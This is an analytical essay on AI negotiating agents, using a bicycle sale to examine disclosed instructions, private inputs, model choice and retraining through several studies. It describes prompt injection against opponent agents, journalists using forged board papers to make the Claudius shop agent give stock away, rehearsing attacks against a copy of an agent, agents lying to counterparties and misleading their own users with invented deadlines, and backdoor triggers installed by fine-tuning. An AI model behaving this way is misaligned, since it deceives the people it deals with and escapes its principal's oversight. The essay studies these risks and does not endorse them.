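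In the MIT competition, the agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then pushed back on any offer worse than what they had revealed. Its opponents rated the experience so poorly that it ranked in the bottom 4% of entrants on that measure, and it lost the overall prize as a result. A buyer facing the bicycle seller wouldn't need injection to learn the seller's floor, because the seller has already published it as $50. Injection could still help a buyer who wanted to pay less than that.

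### The newsroom shop

The best-known case of people talking an agent out of its instructions involved little technical trickery. In November 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set up a snack shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The journalist Joanna Stern stocked the shelves and wrote an account of what happened. The agent, Claudius, had much the same job as the one in Anthropic's own office and was instructed to generate profits. It first ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

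Claudius followed its rules strictly while only a handful of people were in its chat channel. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day when everything was free. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then cited a fake company rule, told Claudius it was violating that rule, and demanded that it stop charging. It cut all prices to zero. Around the same time, it bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away, and the shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

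A second version ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a supervising agent that acted as chief executive. For a while it refused all requests for lower prices. Long then supplied a forged company document and minutes from an invented board meeting, which supposedly suspended the chief executive's powers and all for-profit sales. The supervising agent resisted at first but then accepted them, and everything was free again.

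If the board papers had been genuine, giving up on profit might have been the correct response. The weakness was that the agents did not, and perhaps could not, check whether the papers were real. Someone reading the instruction to generate profits could not have foreseen that a PDF could cancel it.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius had lost track of its goals because its context had filled up with messages. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, added that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones customers use. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the newsroom deployment as a deliberate adversarial test and notes that the company had added no new defences against manipulation, so a commercial shop might resist manipulation for longer. The effects of drift and persuasion also can't be separated in this case, because the message history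 was longest when the most people were pressing Claudius.

### Rehearsal against a copy

Publishing the instructions can change the conduct they describe. Suppose the seller tests the agent on typical messages before publication and finds that it accepts $52 in 30% of negotiations. That figure is an average over conversations:

P(accept | s) = Σ P(h) × P(accept | s, h), summed over the conversations h that might take place.

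Disclosure changes P(h), because buyers who have read the instructions can look for the messages that work best on an agent with those instructions. The agent will therefore have different conversations from the ones in the seller's test. The last term stays the same, because the agent would respond to any given message as before.

A buyer with a copy of the agent could word a $52 offer 20 ways and test each wording 50 times. The wording with the highest score may just have been lucky. Even if all 20 had the same true success rate of 30%, the best would typically score about 42%. The buyer would therefore need to retest the leading wordings a few hundred more times and keep one whose advantage lasts. Software can run these tests quickly. When Vaccaro and colleagues planned their competition, they found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough to identify the same winner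 consistently.

Now suppose the buyer finds a message that the agent accepts 95% of the time. Three people who have all read the same instructions would then make different forecasts about the offer of $52:

- The buyer, who knows which message is coming, expects a yes with probability 95%.
- The seller, who relies on the earlier test, expects 30%.
- A second buyer, who is waiting to see whether the bicycle sells and thinks one buyer in five rehearses, expects 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 95%, or 43%.

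Before publication, all of them could reasonably have forecast 30%. In this example, disclosure made the agent more predictable to the manipulator but less predictable to its principal and third parties.

The seller can also rehearse, using a more accurate copy of the agent, because the seller knows the model, the scaffold and any private note. But the seller has to find every weak point in advance, while the buyer needs only one. If the seller rewrites the instructions to remove a weakness, the buyer must be given the new text and can search it again. A seller who has promised not to change the published text cannot make that repair.

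The experiments so far support parts of this argument, but none tests all of it. In *EvoEmo*, which comes closest, Gemini 2.5 Pro sellers resisted every fixed emotion but made concessions to buyers whose sequence of emotions the researchers had optimised for that purpose. Entrants in the MIT competition could practise in a test environment, but the organisers warned them not to tailor their instructions too closely to the practice cases because the final would use different ones. A buyer who rehearses against a copy of the seller's agent, built from its disclosed instructions, avoids this problem if the copy matches the agent, because the practice case is the real one.

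### Defences and how well they work

The simplest defence is to add a warning to the instructions. When Takenami and colleagues told buyers that the seller would use anchoring, the warning reduced anchoring's effect by about a sixth to a half, depending on the model. It worked better on models that reason at length before answering. In one apartment sale that opened at $2,850, a warned buyer using GPT-4o paid $2,400, and one using OpenAI's reasoning model o1 paid $1,950.

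Warnings about duties have worked less well. Liu tried three defences on one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of the agent's duties made no measurable difference. A stricter set-up borrowed from another benchmark reduced breaches, but it also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. The third defence, ordinary code that checked binding steps before they took effect, stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements. It did not stop the agent from revealing secrets, because it did not inspect the messages, but this matters less for a seller who has already published the floor. A check that blocks any sale below $50 would prevent a sale at $40, however well the buyer had rehearsed the message. It would not stop a buyer from getting the bicycle for exactly $50 when the agent might have held out for $65.

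The instructions for the overall winner of the MIT competition combined several methods, including extensive private planning before the talks and safeguards to keep opponents from accessing the plan. The agent made deals in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, but the competition did not show how much of this was due to the safeguards.

A second agent can act as a supervisor, as in the newsroom. After Anthropic introduced one in its office shops, discounts fell by about 80%. But the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it issued many more refunds and store credits. Anthropic noted that the supervisor ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. The company had more success with procedures, such as requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times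 before quoting them.

Newer models resist manipulation better, but tests with fixed messages probably overstate how much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all the manipulative text that Bansal and colleagues planted in their market, yet an agent running on the same model gave away the newsroom's stock. The text in the market was written in advance and stayed the same, while the journalists had days to see what failed and try something else. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in *EvoEmo* show the same difference between fixed and adaptive tactics. A seller who wants to know how an agent will handle counterparties that have read its instructions should therefore test it against people or programs that have read them and can keep trying new tactics.

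The seller could also limit what the buyer can say. If the scaffold passes on only a whole-dollar offer between $1 and $75, the buyer cannot send the agent forged documents, angry messages or injected commands. The seller could run the agent 200 times on each of the 75 possible opening offers, 15,000 runs in all, and publish the acceptance rates along with the instructions. This would show the buyer some of how the agent responds to offers, which the system prompt does not reveal. Low offers could still act as anchors, and two successive offers already allow up to 5,625 combinations, so mapping a long negotiation completely would be impractical. The buyer also could not ask about the brakes or offer to collect the bicycle tonight, which might have been worth more to the seller than another $5.

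## Private information: the principal, retrieved documents, memory and tools

Two buyers read the bicycle seller's four sentences of instructions, and each writes "Would you take $55?" Before answering each buyer, the seller's agent runs the same search for recent sales of similar bicycles, but neither buyer sees the results. The first search finds a sale at $48, and the second finds one at $90. Because $55 is above the first price and well below the second, the agent may accept the first buyer's offer and ask the second buyer for $75.

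The model, the instructions and the conversation are the same in both cases. Only the private inputs (x in the formula a = f(w, s, h, x, u)) differ. A model keeps nothing between calls except its weights, so a private input can affect an offer only if the scaffold writes it into the context as text. The table lists the main kinds of private input.

| Private input | How it enters the context | In the bicycle sale | Can the buyer guess it? |
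|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results | The agent requests a search, and the scaffold adds the result | A recent sale at $48 or $90 | Often, by running a similar search |
| Retrieved documents | The scaffold finds relevant passages in a collection of files and inserts them | A repair record, or a guide to haggling | Rarely |
| Memory | The scaffold saves notes and pastes them into later conversations | "The last three buyers all went up to $65" | Partly, if the buyer took part in the earlier deals |
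| Messages from the principal | The owner writes to the agent in a private channel | "I move on Friday" | Rarely |

### Tool results and retrieved documents

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which agents bargain through tools. One tool makes an offer, another accepts or rejects, and a third looks up an item's highest and lowest past prices. The simulator adds the result to the agent's context, where it can influence the next offer. Both sides can see the price history in the simulator, but in an open market each agent would run its own search.

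The result may also be poor evidence. For items from Craigslist, the researchers had only the posted price, so they used it as the highest past price and half of it as the lowest. An agent that based its opening offer on that range would unknowingly be relying on this convention. A dishonest buyer could also post fake sales at $48 for the seller's agent to find.

Missing tools matter too, since an agent without access to a calendar may promise a delivery it can't arrange.

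Retrieved documents can contain advice as well as facts. Bergemann and colleagues put bargaining strategies in their agents' system prompt, such as opening aggressively, naming precise numbers and making smaller and smaller concessions, so anyone who read the prompt would have seen them. But a seller could move that advice into a file called "negotiation guide" and have the scaffold retrieve it whenever an offer arrives. The model would receive much the same text, while the disclosed instructions would look shorter and friendlier.

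It is less clear how often an agent would follow such a guide when it contradicts the system prompt. The closest evidence comes from the simulated market of Bansal and colleagues, where text planted by dishonest businesses misled some models far more than others. Agents would probably follow a guide from the owner's own files more often than planted text, because it would look much less suspicious.

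An owner can also mislead a buyer by withholding a document from the agent. Suppose the instructions tell the agent to describe the bicycle's faults honestly, but the owner doesn't show it the record of a cracked frame. The agent can then truthfully write that it knows of no faults. Seeing that instruction gives the buyer no reason to trust the owner's choice of what to show the agent.

### Memory of earlier deals

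*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a simple example of memory. At the start of each new negotiation, the scaffold lists the prices of all earlier deals and the agent's reward from each, with an instruction to reflect on them and improve. Two agents with the same system prompt but different histories would therefore begin a negotiation with different text in their prompts.

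In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) measured how much such a history can matter. Their agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, represented six imaginary countries negotiating tariffs and trade shares. One version kept records of past agreements, profiles of its opponents' reliability and its own strategy notes from one game to the next. A second version had the same abilities within a game but lost everything when the game ended. Both versions used the same model and prompt templates.

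In the first three of 20 games, the version with lasting memory scored 58.2 on an index of economic health, and the version without it scored 58.4. In the last three, they scored 73.2 and 65.2. Lasting memory cannot explain the second version's improvement, so the fair measure of memory's effect is the 8-point gap at the end. The index does not measure price. The game also rewards learning because its agreements bring benefits only after a delay, whereas a single bicycle sale would leave less to learn.

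More information does not always lead to a better deal. In the car negotiations of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, agents that received the other side's preferences described them accurately in their private reasoning, but their results did not reliably improve. When only one side had this information, that side often got less in return for its concessions. A buyer who learns that the seller's agent has a file on them therefore still can't tell whether to expect a higher or lower price.

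To separate the possible reasons, Zhang and colleagues keep the counterparty fixed and compare how the agent plays when it has to infer the other side's type, when it is given the correct probability of each type, and when it is told the type. If the agent still falls short of the best possible play when it knows the type, the problem lies in how it uses the information.

### Messages from the principal

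The most direct evidence on private messages comes from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which uses an experimental framework called PRESENT to study how a user's involvement changes an agent's negotiations. The researchers ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, including sales of a car and a bicycle, a contract for an engineer and the division of camping supplies.

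Half the runs had no user on either side, and each agent received its principal's goals and limits in its prompt. In the other half, one side had a user, played by the model GPT-5.6 Terra. This user briefed the agent before the talks, answered its questions during them and had to approve the final deal. The other side saw none of these messages.

Payouts for the side with a user were 13.7% higher on average. The gain was largest in a simple sale of one item (36%) and in a game about splitting $100 (26%). Payouts did not change significantly in two games where the parties divided several kinds of item. In the bicycle sale, the seller asked for $800 and refused anything below $650, while the buyer could pay up to $750. The gain in that game was 12.4%, or at most about $12 of the $100 between their limits. Across models, the gain ranged from 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a statistically insignificant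 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Agents with a user held out longer. They made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 without one, and they usually conceded less each time. Pan and colleagues then limited what the user did:

| User's involvement | Change in payout | Agents that misbehaved towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 3.7% |
| Opening consultation only | +7.0% | 4.1% |
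| Full | +13.7% | 5.5% |

An opening consultation alone produced about half of the gain, and a passive user produced none. In a smaller test with four of the models, the opening consultation produced a larger share of the gain, 18.6% out of 24.0%.

Misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled when the user was fully involved, and longer negotiations explained about a third of the increase. Most of the misconduct consisted of false statements about the negotiation, such as claiming that the other side had raised its offer by $1,000 when the increase was $200. Invented deadlines also became more common, though they stayed below 1%. A language model judged the conduct, and its verdicts agreed well with one researcher's labels on 20 transcripts.

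The misconduct had almost no correlation with payouts. Agents also misled their own users in 14.3% of runs. One agent told its user that it would finalise the deal unless it heard otherwise within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. The bicycle buyer can't tell from the disclosed instructions whether the owner is in contact with the agent, so the buyer doesn't know which rate of false statements to expect.

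### What the experiment held fixed

Pan and colleagues kept the game, goals and preferences the same with and without a user, but the agent's prompt changed. Without a user, the bicycle seller's prompt contained the asking price and the minimum price. With a user, the user had those details instead, and the prompt included an instruction to ask for guidance. A counterparty who had read both prompts would have seen the difference, so the headline figure of 13.7% does not isolate the effect of hidden messages.

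The comparison between kinds of user comes much closer to holding the instructions fixed. According to the prompts in the paper's appendix, the agent's standing prompt was the same whether its user was passive, gave only an opening consultation or took part throughout. The passive user's first message copied the private information word for word, and later replies were just "I'll leave it to you." With the same prompt and the same underlying preferences, the change in payout varied from −0.3% to 13.7% depending on what the user wrote.

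The remaining difference was that a fully involved user could reject a deal, while a passive one always approved. This seems to have mattered little. In the smaller test, the gain was 22.5% without the approval step and 24.0% with it. The gain also stayed the same, at 24.2%, when the agent had the preferences in its prompt and could consult a user.

Advice from a capable model may help an agent more than advice from a typical bicycle owner would, and the gain depended on which model gave the advice. In the $100 game, GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent gained 20.8% when the user was another copy of Terra and 5.1% when the user was Claude Sonnet 5. In the bicycle game, it gained 8.0% with Terra as the user and 13.7% with Sonnet 5. To predict the size of the effect, a counterparty would need to know who was advising the agent, and even that might not be enough in a new game.

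### When a preference becomes a limit

Pan and colleagues call it preference hardening when an agent presents its user's flexible preference to the other side as a fixed limit. One user described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable". Preference hardening occurred in 2.9% of runs without a user and 17.4% of runs with one. It had almost no relation to payouts. The researchers did not count it as misconduct because it can be a legitimate bargaining tactic.

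Suppose the buyer has read the agent's instructions, which set the bicycle's minimum price at $50. The owner privately writes to the agent, "I'd love to get $65", and the agent tells the buyer, "I can't go below $65." The buyer cannot tell from the instructions whether the owner privately raised the minimum or the agent presented a wish as a limit.

The rate of hardening affects how far the buyer should believe the agent. Say the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the owner has raised the minimum to $65, and that the agent would always report such a change. If agents also invent the limit in 17.4% of the remaining cases, the chance that the claim is true is

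0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.174) = 39%.

With a hardening rate of 2.9%, it would be 79%. Other agents falsely claim that their owners have raised the minimum, so an owner who really has raised it finds it harder to convince the buyer.

### The same rule applied to different information

Private information can stop a deal even when both agents follow fair rules exactly. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows this with a mathematical model. The seller's agent estimates what the item is worth to the buyer, an amount written m^S, and promises to leave the buyer a share η of it. The buyer's agent makes its own estimate, m^B, and insists on a share σ. The seller's price and the buyer's limit are

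price = (1 − η) × m^S and limit = (1 − σ) × m^B.

A sale takes place only if the price is no higher than the limit. When the two shares are equal, m^S must be no higher than m^B, so two agents with the same rule will fail to trade whenever the seller's agent has the higher estimate.

Suppose each agent in the bicycle sale has to leave the buyer 20% of the value. The bicycle is worth either $60 or $100 to the buyer, with equal probability, and each agent gets a private hint about which. The seller's hint is right 78% of the time and the buyer's 72%, the accuracies Xie uses in one illustration. After a high hint, the seller's agent estimates the value at 0.78 × $100 + 0.22 × $60, or $91.20, and charges 80% of that, about $73. The same method gives the other figures.

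| Seller's hint | Buyer's hint | How often | Price | Buyer's limit | Buyer's limit after learning the seller's hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 31% | $73 | $71 | $77 |
| High | Low | 19% | $73 | $57 | $67 |
| Low | High | 19% | $55 | $71 | $61 |
| Low | Low | 31% | $55 | $57 | $51 |

At the original limits, there is no sale when the seller's hint is high, which is half the time. Yet a sale would always benefit both, because the bicycle is always worth at least $60 to the buyer and the seller would take $50. When both hints are high, the seller's minimum is $2 above the buyer's maximum, because the seller's hint is more accurate and so moves its estimate further. *When Trade Produces Knowledge* (2026) uses a related model to make the same point, that two agents can "disagree without either making a computational error".

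In this part of Xie's model, the seller's agent names the price its rule produces and does not haggle. Real agents would probably close a $2 gap. A $16 gap, as in the second row, is harder to close, and the buyer's agent might reasonably conclude that the seller had broken its promise of a fair price.

### Proof of the rule and proof of the information

Xie distinguishes execution evidence, which the seller could offer to prove that the promised rule produced the price, from signal evidence, which could prove what information the rule used. In the second row of the table, execution evidence would show that the seller had not cheated, but it would not make the bicycle worth more to the buyer or make the price acceptable.

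Signal evidence does change the buyer's estimate. In the first row, if the buyer's agent learns that the seller's hint was high, its limit rises to $77 and the sale goes ahead. In the last row, if it learns that the hint was low, its limit drops to $51 and a sale that would have happened at $55 fails. The two rows are equally common, so revealing the hint changes which deals fail but not how many.

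A buyer's agent can also combine the two kinds of evidence. If it knows the 20% rule, it can divide the $73 price by 0.8 to recover the seller's estimate of about $91. This works only if the seller's agent used the rule, which proof of execution would confirm. Neither kind of evidence establishes what the bicycle is worth.

Xie also lists what a buyer would need to verify for a full claim about a price: what the principal authorised, what data the agent used, and whether the agreed program produced the offer. In a simple version of the model, overall coverage is the product of the coverage of each item, so covering 90% of each gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A genuine system prompt helps show what the principal authorised, but if the buyer has no evidence about the data, overall coverage is zero.

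Xie's paper is theoretical, and its agents apply their rules perfectly. Language-model agents sometimes break theirs, so buyers have more reason to want execution evidence than the model implies. (What technical form such proof could take is a separate question.)

### Private facts and hidden instructions

One possible objection is that private information is a normal part of bargaining, so disclosed instructions are no worse for leaving it out. Bergemann and colleagues treat private reservation prices as the standard case, in which neither side knows whether a deal is possible. They also cite a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. It shows that when both reservation prices are private, no trading procedure can in general secure every worthwhile deal if people join voluntarily, have an incentive to be truthful and receive no outside subsidy. Some worthwhile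 deals would therefore fail however the parties instructed their agents.

The objection is right about facts such as a reservation price. If a seller's disclosed instructions say "never go below the minimum that I will give you privately", the buyer learns that a minimum exists and how the agent should use it, and can then reason about each possible value. The disclosed text describes a rule g, and the agent's action is g(h, k), where h is the conversation and k is the private fact. The buyer knows what g is supposed to be but not k, which is roughly the situation of anyone bargaining with a person.

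A hidden instruction replaces g. If a retrieved negotiation guide tells the agent to ignore the minimum whenever a buyer offers cash, a buyer who reasons from the disclosed rule will get the wrong answer for every possible k. The buyer would have been better off knowing that the instructions were incomplete. Keeping such text private is closer to misrepresenting the agent's instructions than to simply withholding information.

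*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) distinguishes how much delay actually hurts a principal from the patience that the principal writes into the agent's prompt. In the bicycle example, "I move on Friday" is a fact, while "bargain as if you had all month" is an instruction. Across the paper's 9,840 negotiations between agents, the patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation in how the two sides split the gain, counting only variation caused by factors the experiment changed. Liang and Xu announced the settings to both sides, so they did not test what happens when one side hides them. But the size of the effect suggests that one hidden line about patience could matter more than the four sentences the buyer has read.

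A private input can be treated as a hidden instruction if the disclosed text does not allow for that kind of input. "The owner may set a higher minimum" allows for a number, and "the agent may look up recent sales" allows for the $48 or the $90. Neither allows for a guide that cancels the minimum. By this test, even the bicycle seller's private change from $50 to $65 is a hidden instruction, because the published text gives the minimum as $50 and does not mention that it can change.

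The test applies to what the principal wrote, but a model that processes facts and commands as one stream of text may not distinguish between them. For example, an owner may mention that similar bicycles sell for $48 only to inform the agent, and the agent may treat this as permission to accept less than the owner's minimum price.

### Whether to disclose every input

A seller could try to solve this by showing the buyer everything the agent reads, which is technically easy because the scaffold already handles all of the text. But the full record would include the owner's note about Friday, which would weaken the seller's position, and perhaps the names and offers of earlier buyers, who never agreed to share them. The record would also keep growing during the talks. Owners who knew the buyer was reading would write different messages or stop writing, so the agent would lose some of the help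 that raised payouts in PRESENT.

Sellers might instead disclose only the inputs that help them. A seller whose agent found the $90 sale would show it to support a high price. In principle, this pushes other sellers to disclose too. Suppose every agent makes one search, which finds a sale at $48, $70 or $90 with equal probability, and buyers know this. If only sellers with $90 show their results, buyers will assume that silent sellers found $59 on average. A seller with $70 then gains by showing it too, and buyers will infer that any seller who stays silent found $48.

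The pressure disappears if buyers cannot tell how many searches took place. An agent could run ten searches and show only the best result, much as a seller could rerun the agent and send only the most favourable reply. The buyer therefore needs evidence both that the agent read a document and that it read nothing else important.

In Xie's model, sellers may supply too little proof because part of the benefit goes to the buyer, who no longer has to spend time checking. They may supply too much when the proof mainly helps them justify higher prices. In one numerical example, proof that the seller had followed a restrained pricing rule led the buyer to drop a strict requirement, and the seller's payoff rose from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof. The buyer needed evidence about the rule but did not have to see all of the seller's information.

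In the bicycle sale, the seller could publish a list of the sources the agent may consult and the values the seller may set privately, and promise to send the agent no messages once the talks begin. The seller would give a copy of the opening briefing to a third party, who could later check it against the published rules. In PRESENT, agents whose users gave only an opening consultation kept about half of the payout gain, so this promise would probably lower the seller's payout. The buyer would still bargain without knowing what the briefing contained.

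## The same instructions on a different model, or on one secretly retrained

Suppose the bicycle seller publishes the list of sources, leaves the briefing with a third party and sends the agent nothing more. The seller can still change the price by running the agent on another model. In the formula a = f(w, s, h, x, u), only the weights, w, would differ.

### Opus against Haiku in one market

Anthropic's Project Deal came close to testing this. Each of the 69 participants kept the same instructions in four parallel copies of the market. Two copies used only Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model, and the other two mixed it at random with Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and after the experiment participants handed over the goods their agents had sold in it.

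Anthropic could therefore compare the two models on the same people and the same items. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, through Opus in one and Haiku in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. In a calculation covering all 782 sales in the four markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was $20.05, so changing the model on either side moved the price by roughly an eighth.

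Like the folding bicycle that sold for $65 or $38, a laboratory-grown ruby sold for very different prices depending on which model was selling it. Opus asked $60, and rival buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35. Their asking prices were already $20 apart, which was most of the final $30 gap.

Opus may owe part of its advantage to finding better trading partners. Anthropic notes that the agents chose their own deals, so its estimates may overstate the model's effect on price. The raw averages are even less reliable. Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55, but the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45 for the same items. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in the goods.

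The effect can also be much smaller. In simulated retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. That would still be $500 on a $25,000 car.

### How much the instructions mattered

Some participants in Project Deal asked for hard bargaining, so the project also allows a comparison between instructions. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark those that contained such a request. The table compares the estimated effects of the model with those of aggressive instructions. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if the true effect were zero, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

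| What differed | Outcome | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku | Deals completed | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Opus instead of Haiku | Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, as seller | Price | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, as buyer | Price | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Aggressive instructions, as seller | Chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 |
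| Aggressive instructions, as seller | Price, allowing for asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 |
| Aggressive instructions, as buyer | Price | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

The agents did follow requests about style. The person who bought the folding bicycle had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent described wiping a tear from its eye and holding its hat to its chest, and called itself a humble cowpoke. But it bargained like any other haggler, settling at $65, the midpoint between $55 and $75.

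Anthropic concluded that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions. Its evidence about models is stronger than its evidence about instructions, because it assigned models at random while participants chose their own instructions. People who want hard bargaining may also own different things and price them differently. Their selling agents asked about $26 more on average, and these higher asking prices explained most of the agents' advantage. That suggests the numbers in the instructions had more effect than the tone, although some of those items may have been worth more.

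The experiment was also too small to measure the effect of tone precisely. It found no significant effect on price, but a p-value of 0.778 on an effect of $0.56 implies a margin of error of about $3.90 either way. The true effect of aggressive instructions could be anything from an extra cost of about $4.50 to a saving of about $3.30, which would be bigger than the estimated saving from using Opus.

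The friendly setting may also have reduced the effect of tone. One participant told Claude it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", and Anthropic had not tried to make the market competitive. Anthropic mentions a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

The MIT competition is the clearest evidence that instructions can matter. All its agents ran on one model, so lasting differences between entrants had to come from what they wrote. The published study covered more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan, enough for most of the luck to average out. The entrants Vaccaro and colleagues studied designed and refined their prompts over several rounds, and some wrote whole procedures, such as planning in private before making an offer. Unlike a request to be tough, which may change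 only how the agent sounds, a procedure changes what it does at each turn.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a better book. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The repeats reduce the role of luck, and Anthropic varied the instructions itself, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier comparison.

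The market's biggest shortcoming, however, was that the agents knew too little about their owners' tastes, so even one that traded skilfully could come back with the wrong book. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would have given 50%.

Whether the model matters more than the instructions depends on which models and instructions the experimenter compares. If the bicycle seller changed "do not accept less than $50" to "do not accept less than $70", an obedient agent would refuse $55 on any model, and no change of weights could have a larger effect on that offer. A buyer reading the four sentences should therefore pay more attention to the $75 and the $50 than to "friendly but firm". Even the numbers need some caution, because in Stanford HAI's example of an iPhone sale, the buyer hoped to spend $500 and the agent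 bought the phone for $900.

### Models from different developers

Both of Anthropic's markets used only Claude models, and models from different developers can differ far more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on the same 38 games. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People playing a single round cooperate about 37% of the time on average.

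Models that behave similarly for most of a game can behave differently at the end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Someone who had watched nine cooperative rounds would need to know which model was playing to predict the tenth.

Affonso describes the developer as the best predictor of cooperation, and the four larger Claude models do fall between 69% and 71.5%. But OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so for those two companies the developer's name alone says little. A firm that replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini and kept its instructions would have seen cooperation fall from 50.3% to 6.3%. (Affonso writes that the newer model defects 33 times more often. On these figures, defection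 less than doubles, from about 50% to 94%.)

These results are less informative about haggling over a price. Affonso found that models that cooperated more did not demand less in bargaining games. When different models played each other, their average demands fell between 32% and 51% of the amount at stake. If the bicycle's seller wants at least $50 and the buyer would pay up to $80, they have $30 to divide, and demands in that range would put the price between about $59.60 and $65.30. The choice of model could matter much more if the seller had made a conditional offer and the buyer needed to know whether the agent would honour it.

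Models have more room to differ when they haggle in words. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain in scenarios adapted from business-school courses, with up to six rounds of free-form messages. GPT-5 was clearly the best at haggling over a single price, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 lagged behind. The models also differed in how often they lied. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32%, while the rates for xAI's models were in single digits or just above. A buyer who relies on the agent's word about the bicycle's brakes would want to know which model the agent uses.

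Zhu, Cui and colleagues added a scaffold, program code that made each model keep track of the other side's preferences and plan every round. In a job-offer exercise between two copies of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80% of the largest possible joint gain without the scaffold and 90% with it. Pairs of business students averaged 87%. GPT-5 barely changed, at 96% and 97%. A counterparty who knew only that the other side used Opus 4.5 would therefore not know whether to expect a worse negotiator than a trained student or a slightly better one.

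A model's record on one task may also not carry over to another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba as agents for different users who had to share resources, such as a budget or a group food order. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and how often they did so varied considerably with the model and the task. More evidence on bargaining is coming from an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, which Yale announced in December 2026. The announcement did not name the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

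### How retraining changes an agent without changing its instructions

A seller does not have to switch to a different product to change the weights. Fine-tuning starts with an existing model and a set of example conversations, each ending in the reply that the trainer wants. For each example, the software calculates how improbable the model finds that reply:

L = −log P(reply | context, w)

The training program then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, L, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L. After many examples, the model is more likely to give the desired kind of reply, including in conversations that were not among the examples.

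Take the earlier agent that accepted $55 in 27% of runs, with scores of 1 for "accept" and 2 for "counter". Suppose the seller trains it on transcripts of sellers who hold out for the full price, and the score for "counter" rises to 5. The chance of acceptance falls to 1.8%, with no change to the system prompt. (The same method could give an agent a surrogate goal that its prompt never mentions.)

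Retraining a model can be cheap. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them. For the large model GPT-3, this cut the number of trained values by a factor of up to 10,000. Someone selling a single bicycle would have little reason to retrain a model, but a marketplace that bargains for thousands of sellers might train one on its own most profitable sales.

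Training a model on one subject can also change its behavior on others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. A company that retrained a model for some other purpose could likewise change how the model bargains without intending to, and the instructions it had honestly disclosed would no longer be a reliable guide to that bargaining.

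### Conduct that appears only on a trigger

Retraining can also install conduct that appears only in certain circumstances. The trainer includes ordinary examples with ordinary replies, along with examples that contain some cue, called a trigger, and end in a different kind of reply. The result is a set of weights w* that behaves like the original w almost everywhere:

f(w*, s, h, x, u) = f(w, s, h, x, u) in nearly every conversation without the trigger,

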